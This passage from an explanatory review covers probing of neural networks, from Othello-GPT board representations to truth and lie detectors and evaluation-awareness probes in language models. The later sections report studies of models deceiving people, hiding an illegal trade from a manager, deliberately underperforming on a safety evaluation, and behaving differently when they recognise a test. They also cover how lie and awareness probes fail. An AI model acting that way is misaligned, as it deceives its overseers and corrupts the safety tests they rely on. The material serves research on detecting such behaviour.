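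Using a nonlinear probe instead of a linear one lowers the error by almost 19 points on the network trained on random games, but by barely a point on the untrained network, so the probe's extra capacity isn't enough to work out the board by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that training had produced a nonlinear representation of the board.

### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a position, changed one square to get an altered board $B'$, and adjusted the hidden state $x$ until the probe gave $B'$:

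$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the trained probe, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. This is the same idea as the correction in *Under the Hood*, but with a nonlinear probe and a deliberately false target. Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also use unedited hidden states from earlier moves and can restore the original colour after a single edit.

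If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, the network's $N$ most probable moves should be exactly those. The researchers counted the moves wrongly included plus those missing. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors, which occurred because the network predicted moves for the original board, to 0.12.

They also tried 1,000 boards that can't arise in any legal game, and the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No memorized game could have supplied the right moves for these boards. The experiment also passes the test for Harding's third criterion, because a false value in the hidden state produced moves that would be right if the value were true.

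### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). At the best layer, a linear probe with these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly. With the labels black, white and empty, a linear probe had reached only 75.0% and a nonlinear probe 98.7%.

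For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries for a square with a disc on it. The first is 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white.

| Hidden state | Owner of the disc | Current player | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | mine | black | black |
| (−1, 1) | yours | black | white |
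| (1, −1) | mine | white | white |
| (−1, −1) | yours | white | black |

A linear probe with weights $(1,0)$ reads the owner perfectly. But the two black discs are at opposite corners of a square, and so are the two white ones, so no straight line separates the colours. Trained on these four states, logistic regression would give each colour a probability of one half every time. A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units, since

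$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1-h_2)$$

is 2 for both black discs and 0 for both white ones. The choice of data matters too. If the researchers had only used positions in which black was the current player, a linear probe could have read the colour, because colour and owner would then be the same thing.

This also explains the original error rate. Discs occupy 47% of the squares in the data, so a probe that identified every empty square but picked disc colours at random would be wrong on about 24% of all squares. The linear probes on Li and colleagues' trained networks were wrong 20% to 24% of the time, so they were probably detecting little more than whether a square was empty.

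The new labels make sense in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both players and a network that represents the board this way can treat every turn alike. Nanda and colleagues found support for this in some attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions), which drew only on every second move, and so on one player's moves.

Their study has no good baseline for the new labels. They report that a linear probe on an untrained network classified only 34% to 37% of squares correctly, which is worse than always answering "empty", so something must have gone wrong with that probe. The evidence from editing doesn't depend on the baseline. When Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' more complicated method.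 Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc from the represented board, with 0.02 errors on average.

However, the network doesn't always work out the board before the moves. In the second half of a game, it often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the complete board. Edits still worked in this phase, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, and that some need only part of the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented. It also cites probing studies that found representations consistent with the real board in chess models.

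### Probabilities over hidden states

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but many other sequences only partly reveal the state of the process that generated them. The best prediction of the next token then depends on how probable each possible state is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent these probabilities.

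They generated their training data with hidden Markov models. Such a process is always in one of a few states. At each step, it produces a token and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. The table gives the probability that a process in the state on the left produces an A and ends up in the state at the top.

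| Current state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

These nine numbers form the matrix $T^{(A)}$, and there are similar matrices for B and C.

The observer's belief state is a list $\eta$ of the probabilities of the three states. After a token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new list

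$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries. Suppose that the observer starts with equal probabilities and sees an A:

1. Multiply: $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)\,T^{(A)} = (0.2833,\ 0.0250,\ 0.0250)$.
2. Add up the entries to get 0.3333, the probability of seeing an A.
3. Divide by this sum: $\eta' = (0.85,\ 0.075,\ 0.075)$.

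The process is now probably in state 1. If the next token is a B, the same calculation gives about $(0.36, 0.59, 0.05)$. Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, so every sequence of tokens leads to a point. For Mess3, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3, then fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional final hidden states to the correct belief states. The regression's predictions reproduced the fractal, and did so almost as well when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, all the predictions fell near the centre of the triangle, so the regression can't produce the fractal from arbitrary vectors.

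Mess3 is an easy case because the belief state can be calculated from the correct next-token probabilities. From the table above, the probability that the next token is an A is $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_1$, and the same formula holds for B with $\eta_2$ and for C with $\eta_3$. The final hidden state had to determine these probabilities anyway, so the result mainly adds that they can be read off linearly.

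Their other process is better evidence. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they don't, and then repeats. An observer who has worked out that the next bit is the first of a group gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and so does an observer who has worked out that it is the second. These two belief states are different but lead to the same immediate prediction, so a network needs to distinguish them only to predict later tokens.

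For this process, no single layer gave a good fit, but the hidden states of all layers together did. Distances between the fitted belief states matched the true distances closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). Joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier to get. But the fit improved as the network's predictions improved during training, so the extra inputs alone don't explain it.

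Shai and colleagues didn't edit the belief states, so their result shows that a probe can read these states but not that the network uses them. They say they haven't tested whether the network carries out Bayesian updates. They also mention later work that found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

In a game like Othello, an observer who has seen all the moves knows the exact board, so the theory predicts that a network will represent it. The theory doesn't specify the form of that representation, because a belief state would need a separate entry for every possible board, and Othello-GPT's hidden states have only 512 entries. Nanda and colleagues found that the network stores the board square by square, which takes much less space.

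### Places and dates in language models

Llama-2 learned from ordinary text, and its training didn't single out any particular state to track. Gurnee and Tegmark could still use linear probes to read the coordinates of places from its hidden states. The probes became more accurate over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they worked better on larger models. They were less accurate at finer scales, with an $R^2$ of only 0.359 for places within New York City, even in the largest model.

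To check that the probe hadn't simply learned where each country lies, Gurnee and Tegmark left out all the places in one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the missing country.

For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. The table shows the results for the largest Llama-2 model.

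| What the researchers left out | Error when the probe's training data included it | Error when they left it out |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| A US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| A borough of New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| A century, for the deaths of historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 |

The probe did much better than guessing on countries left out of its training data, so it can't rely only on a list of countries. It usually put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They concede that the model might instead represent membership in overlapping regions of various sizes. A probe that had learned where "Scandinavia" or "the tropics" lie could then place a missing country approximately.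 The evidence for dates looks stronger, since leaving out a century made almost no difference.

Even if the coordinates are in the hidden states, the model may not use them when it answers a question. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights resembled the probes' directions and tested whether they affected the model's predictions. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing its activity at different values changed the model's prediction of a work's release decade. The researchers used nine other neurons from the same layer as a comparison. This is decent evidence that the model uses information about time, though the test covered only one song, one film and one book.

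The evidence that models use a map of places is weaker than the evidence that they use an Othello board. Switching off one "space neuron" made the model worse at completing phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe", but a model could complete that phrase by knowing the continent, without any coordinates. A test comparable to the Othello edits would move a city on the represented map and check whether the model's answers about distances and neighbours changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't attempt this, and they only conjecture that the coordinates belong to a larger world model.

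### Accurate predictions from an inconsistent map

A network can pass the usual tests and still lack a consistent picture of the world that produced its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. Each column holds 1,000 discs, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A model that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Checking only the next move can't reveal the problem, because most positions allow the same next moves and differ only in which much longer sequences of moves are legal.

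The researchers therefore compared longer continuations with two tests. In the compression test, they take two sequences that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they take two sequences that lead to different states and check whether the model allows the continuations after one that are valid there but not after the other.

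They applied both tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by the direction of travel at every intersection. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. For all three, the most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. The table below gives the other results in percent. "Distinction" is the share of distinguishing continuations that the network got right. For the last column, the researchers replaced a tenth of the network's turns with random legal ones.

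| Training routes | Linear probe for the current intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 8 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 92 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The network trained on the shortest routes gives the clearest reason to be cautious about probes. A linear probe found the network's current position 91% of the time, yet when one turn in ten was a detour, the network almost never reached its destination by a valid route. Even with detours at 1% of turns, only 69% of its routes were valid. The probe was scored on ordinary journeys, and detours produce sequences unlike any in the network's training data. Researchers would have to test the probe on such sequences for it to show whether the network still keeps track of its position.

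The compression scores are harder to interpret. A pair of sequences fails the test if any continuation the researchers sample is acceptable after one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues count a turn as acceptable if its probability is above 1%, though they also tried other thresholds. The third network failed on half the states but handled detours very well. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a test that doesn't need them.

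They have further evidence against the third network, however. They reconstructed a street map from its routes and got streets that run in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so the network's rare mistakes aren't just random.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did better. It did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the version trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed immediately after forced moves. Li and colleagues' probes had also shown a difference, with errors on 9.4% of squares for the championship network and 1.7% for the other, or about six squares against one on a 64-square board. Vafa and colleagues nevertheless state that the older tests rated the two networks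 about equally.

### Learning a new task from the same network

If a network has learned the laws behind its data, it should apply them to a new problem after a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training networks further on small new tasks. They started with a transformer that predicted the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

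They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none resembled Newton's. It found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities.

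The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they seem, because a program that searches for formulas will return one for any set of poor predictions. The comparison is also partly unfair, because the comparison model received the masses and the transformer saw only positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but almost nothing about that mass can be inferred from the planet's path, since a light planet and a heavy one would follow nearly the same orbit. The missing masses can't easily explain the poor results for our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the network had seen some of the true forces.

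Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained networks on small sets of these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

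This seems to be because the network groups boards by their legal moves. It was more likely to give two different boards the same answer if they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network of another design, Mamba, to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the right legal moves.

These findings are compatible with the successful edits of Othello-GPT, which show that the network uses a representation of the board to predict legal moves. The later experiments test whether a network also relies on the board when it learns something unrelated from a few examples. It may not, because training never rewarded it for distinguishing boards that allow the same moves. A linear probe trained on up to millions of labelled games can find the board whether or not the network relies on it for the new task.

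### Why linear probes work so often

Transformers apply nonlinear functions in every layer, yet linear probes can read board squares, belief states and dates from their hidden states. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture makes this linear readability necessary. They assume that each layer adds its output to the hidden state, that the same weights apply at every position, and that the output layer and the step in which attention copies information between positions are both linear.

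Take a property $f$ that a linear part of the network can read from the hidden state $h(c)$ in any context $c$, so that for some weights $w$

$$w\cdot h(c) = g(f(c)).$$

If $f$ has the same value in two contexts, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$w\cdot\big(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\big) = 0.$$

The two hidden states can then differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$, so everything this part of the network reads about $f$ lies along one direction, the same in every context.

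The proof is correct, but it assumes most of what it is meant to explain. It shows that any property a linear readout can recover has a fixed direction, but not that a network must store a given property in a linearly readable form. The MLPs in each layer are nonlinear, so they can use properties that no linear readout could recover.

An experiment by Saurez and colleagues further supports the argument. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, using a nonlinear output layer instead of a linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too. So a nonlinear output layer makes a linear representation optional, at least on this task. This is some evidence against a rival explanation by Jiang and colleagues,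 who attribute linear representations to next-token prediction and the way gradient descent works. Both explanations could be partly right, since a linear output layer may allow several solutions and training may favour some of them.

There are known exceptions to linear representation. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the process with two random bits perfectly, but whose hidden states don't represent the belief states linearly. They also cite a study that found language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe can still identify each day, because a straight line can separate any one corner of a seven-sided figure from the others, but no single direction orders the days from Monday to Sunday. In Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe can read a disc's colour from the hidden states, but a linear probe can't. The output layer doesn't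 need the colour, because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

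## Since 2022: probing language models for truth, lies and awareness of being tested

Researchers have no dependable way to get the right labels when they probe a language model for whether it believes a statement, is lying, or suspects that it is being tested. By contrast, the rules of Othello determine what is on every square, and a linguist can usually say which noun is the subject of a sentence.

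A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is lying if it represents the statement as false, and is otherwise making an honest mistake. Checking an atlas doesn't reveal what the model believes, and some critics deny that language models have beliefs at all, so researchers need working definitions of belief and lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model if it answers several related questions consistently, and reports that larger models do so more often. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset called Liars' Bench, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

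Both definitions are workable, but a probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples. If every lie in the data comes after an instruction to deceive, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie.

### Training on true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that representing whether a statement is true helps a model predict text, because a correction is more likely to follow a false claim such as "The sun orbits the Earth". They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For five topics, they took the facts from tables and made false sentences by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", so the true and false sentences contain similar words.

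They trained a probe with three hidden layers on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. The same kind of classifier scored only 54% on BERT's sentence vectors. OPT did no better when asked directly whether the sentences were true, even with a few solved examples in the prompt. The probe was apparently extracting information that didn't readily appear in the model's answers. Its accuracy varied widely by topic; for OPT, it was 81% on cities and 61% on animals.

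### Finding a truth direction without labels

People can't label statements whose truth they don't know, and these are the ones for which a truth probe would be most useful. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

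1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$).
2. Store the model's hidden state at the end of each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe $p$ on these states to minimize

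$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the reading that gave the higher accuracy, so 50% is the lowest possible accuracy.

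CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that the two possible answers were equally common. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, one of the models, with wrongly answered questions placed before the real one. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to recover what the model knew even when its answers were wrong, though the extra text may have confused the model instead of prompting it to give false answers, since models behaved much the same when the added questions had correct answers. Burns and colleagues didn't test CCS on models that were actively lying.

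### Other opposites fit just as well

CCS relies on the assumption that few features besides truth take opposite values for a statement and its negation. The table shows the outputs of three possible probes for two statements and their negations.

| What the probe detects | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | "The Earth is flat" | "The Earth is not flat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
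| Truth | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Absence of "not" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first two probes have the same loss, though only the first is related to truth. Each pair of probabilities adds up to one and the smaller is 0.01, so the loss is $0 + 0.01^2$.

Subtracting the averages is supposed to rule out the second probe, but there are many other opposites. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions will do. If $h$ is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$, and its loss on every pair is

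$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They gave the model movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than guessing on the reviews. Many of its probes instead identified the added word perfectly, and which ones did so depended only on their random initial weights.

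In another experiment, the prompt gave the opinion of a character, as in "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result is harder to interpret than the "Banana" one, because the prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The model may have come to agree with her, in which case the probes could have been detecting the model's own opinion.

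CCS probably finds the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, whatever it is. Burns and colleagues also tried taking the direction in which the differences between paired hidden states varied most, without requiring consistency, and reached 70.1%, about a point less than CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

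### Sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods on LLaMA-30B using simple statements and their negations. CCS reached a low loss but was only 50% to 57% accurate. In the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

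They had subtracted the averages, as Burns and colleagues recommend. But these figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, and *LEACE* proved that giving two groups equal averages prevents only linear classifiers from separating them. This may explain why the probe could still detect negation, but it doesn't vindicate the method, because none of the other versions they tried found the truth either.

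Probes trained with labels failed in a different way, often misclassifying negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes using Azaria and Mitchell's method, leaving scientific facts out of the training data. The probes classified 81% to 83% of these facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

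A probe meant to read a model's beliefs must at least handle negation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) argues that if the truth values a probe assigns are inconsistent with one another, the probe hasn't revealed a belief.

More training data might solve the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem that more data can't easily fix. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. The true ones also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" could do very well on all the available test data but fail on a truth that few people accept.

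Even a probe that accurately tracks truth may not be measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt Harding's requirement that the model must use the information the probe finds.

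### Two directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023) replied with more encouraging results in *The Geometry of Truth*. A linear probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones, but a probe trained on both kinds, from a single topic, worked on other topics and other kinds of statement. Editing hidden states also made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is evidence that the models use this information. It was still unclear whether there is one direction for truth or a separate one for each kind of statement.

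Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions explain most of the pattern. They approximate the hidden state of a statement on topic $i$ as

$$\hat a = \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated ones it points the opposite way. The product $\tau p$ is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without its "not". A model might represent this just by registering that "Paris" and "France" belong together.

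For example, let $\mu_i = (0,0)$, $t_G = (1,0)$ and $t_P = (0,1.2)$. For affirmative statements, the difference between the true and false averages points along $t_G + t_P = (1,1.2)$, so a probe trained only on these statements could have weights in that direction.

| Statement | True? | Hidden state | Score with weights (1, 1.2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 1.2) | 2.44 | 1 |
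| Paris is in Spain | no | (−1, −1.2) | −2.44 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | (1, −1.2) | −0.44 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 1.2) | 0.44 | −1 |

The first probe gets both negated statements wrong. On negated statements, the true and false averages differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$, and the probe's scores for them differ by

$$2\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big).$$

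If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, this is negative, and such a probe does worse than guessing. That would explain Levinstein and Herrmann's scores around 40%, though their probes weren't linear. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe find $t_G$, which works for all four.

Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Projecting hidden states onto $t_G$ separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 in Llama-3-8B. After the researchers removed both directions, a new probe could still tell true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics. Hidden states therefore also contain cues that correlate with truth only within one topic, and a probe trained on a single topic can rely on them.

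### The 94% figure

To build a lie detector, Bürger and colleagues reduced each hidden state to two numbers, its positions along $t_G$ and along a direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, and trained logistic regression on them. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that the detector classified unambiguous lies and truths with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

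The original figure, 93.8%, comes from a small set of 26 role-play scenarios. In one, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. Each scenario had one version with an incentive to lie and one without, and the model produced four replies to each version, 208 in total. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, and the test used only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The other half were ambiguous or fit neither category.

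An accuracy of 93.8% on 104 replies means about six errors. The paper's margin of 1.5 points covers only the variation from training the detector on different samples. With a test this small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, even if the replies were independent. The uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the replies come from the same scenarios.

The comparison with other methods is informative. All four detectors learned from simple factual statements. The table gives accuracies in percent.

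| Detector | New topics | Role-play lies |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Difference between the true and false averages | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Logistic regression on the whole hidden state | 94.6 | 79 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 |

Logistic regression did best on new topics but lost over 15 points on the role-plays. A probe's performance on factual statements is therefore a poor predictor of how well it detects lies.

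*Understanding Large Language Models* goes further and concludes that the model works out whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers, even when later layers produce a false answer. Bürger and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish this, because they only read the hidden states. They list interventions on the two directions as future work.

### Probing for deception

A model can deceive without stating a simple falsehood, for instance by doing badly on a test on purpose. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) looked for such deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One of their training sets paired two copies of the same factual statement, one after an instruction to be honest and the other after an instruction to be dishonest, so the statement's truth couldn't help the probe distinguish them. Another used replies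 to simple role-playing scenarios.

They tested a probe in more realistic settings. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, makes a trade based on an illegal tip and hides the reason from its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

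Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this insufficient for a robust defence. If one reply in a thousand in production traffic were deceptive, a detector with these error rates would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive reply it caught. It is also unclear what the probe detects. The honest and dishonest versions of a training pair differ only in the instruction, so the probe may respond to the idea of deception in the prompt. If so, test prompts that tell the model to deceive, or give it a motive to, would also set off the probe.

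Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 reasoning models that lie without being told to. Each model was trained to say the opposite of what it believes. Cooney verified the beliefs from the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to other tasks. One detector was a language model that judged this reasoning, and another used the probabilities the models gave to words. The other two were probes, called Apollo and Did-You-Lie. Apollo is presumably the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who worked at Apollo Research.

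Among 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, both probes and the word-probability detector did much worse, though Did-You-Lie kept the most signal. The judge reached 0.82 balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies). That comparison favours the judge because Cooney selected beliefs that were visible in the written reasoning.

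The drop is consistent with the suspicion that probes detect a request to lie, but the extra training may also have changed the hidden states so much that the probes no longer fit them. Either way, Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

Language models sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, which makes safety tests less reliable. Developers usually measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified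 evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

A probe might detect unspoken awareness, but to test the probe, researchers need to know which prompts the model took for tests. Asking the model changes its input. Using the source of the prompt doesn't work either, since a model can mistake a test for an ordinary request or the other way round. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to reveal its awareness in a way they could read:

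1. They trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models, called X100, that add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
2. They collected its replies to benchmark questions and to real users' messages, keeping the benchmark replies that contained the symbol and the replies to users that didn't.
3. They had another model delete everything about evaluations and the symbol from the written reasoning, then trained the model to prefer the edited versions.

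The researchers then told the model in its prompt that it was an X100 model. It added the symbol to 99.7% of replies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Adding to the prompt that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, while adding that it was not an evaluation almost eliminated the symbol on every dataset. The symbol also tended to appear on prompts that the original model had openly called test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on those whose purpose it had found suspicious (−0.09), so the symbol mainly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question.

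Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol as the label for testing ten linear probes. They fitted all ten on the original model, so the probes couldn't learn what the symbol meant, and then applied them to the trained model's hidden states before the symbol appeared. Four were contrast directions, each the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They trained the other six on written reasoning in which the original model did or didn't mention a test.

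The table gives the AUROC of the best of the ten probes and of one of the contrast directions, measured just before the model starts to reason.

| Benchmark | Best probe | Contrast direction |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench (built to study test awareness) | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers (also used to study test awareness) | 0.527 | 0.443 |
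| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The best probe learned from the original model's written reasoning. Its median of 0.661 is poor and depends on a flaw in BBH, where prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make" and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.527. The four contrast directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all did worse than guessing on WildChat. They came from prompts that explicitly identify who is asking, and they apparently don't transfer to prompts where the model has to infer it.

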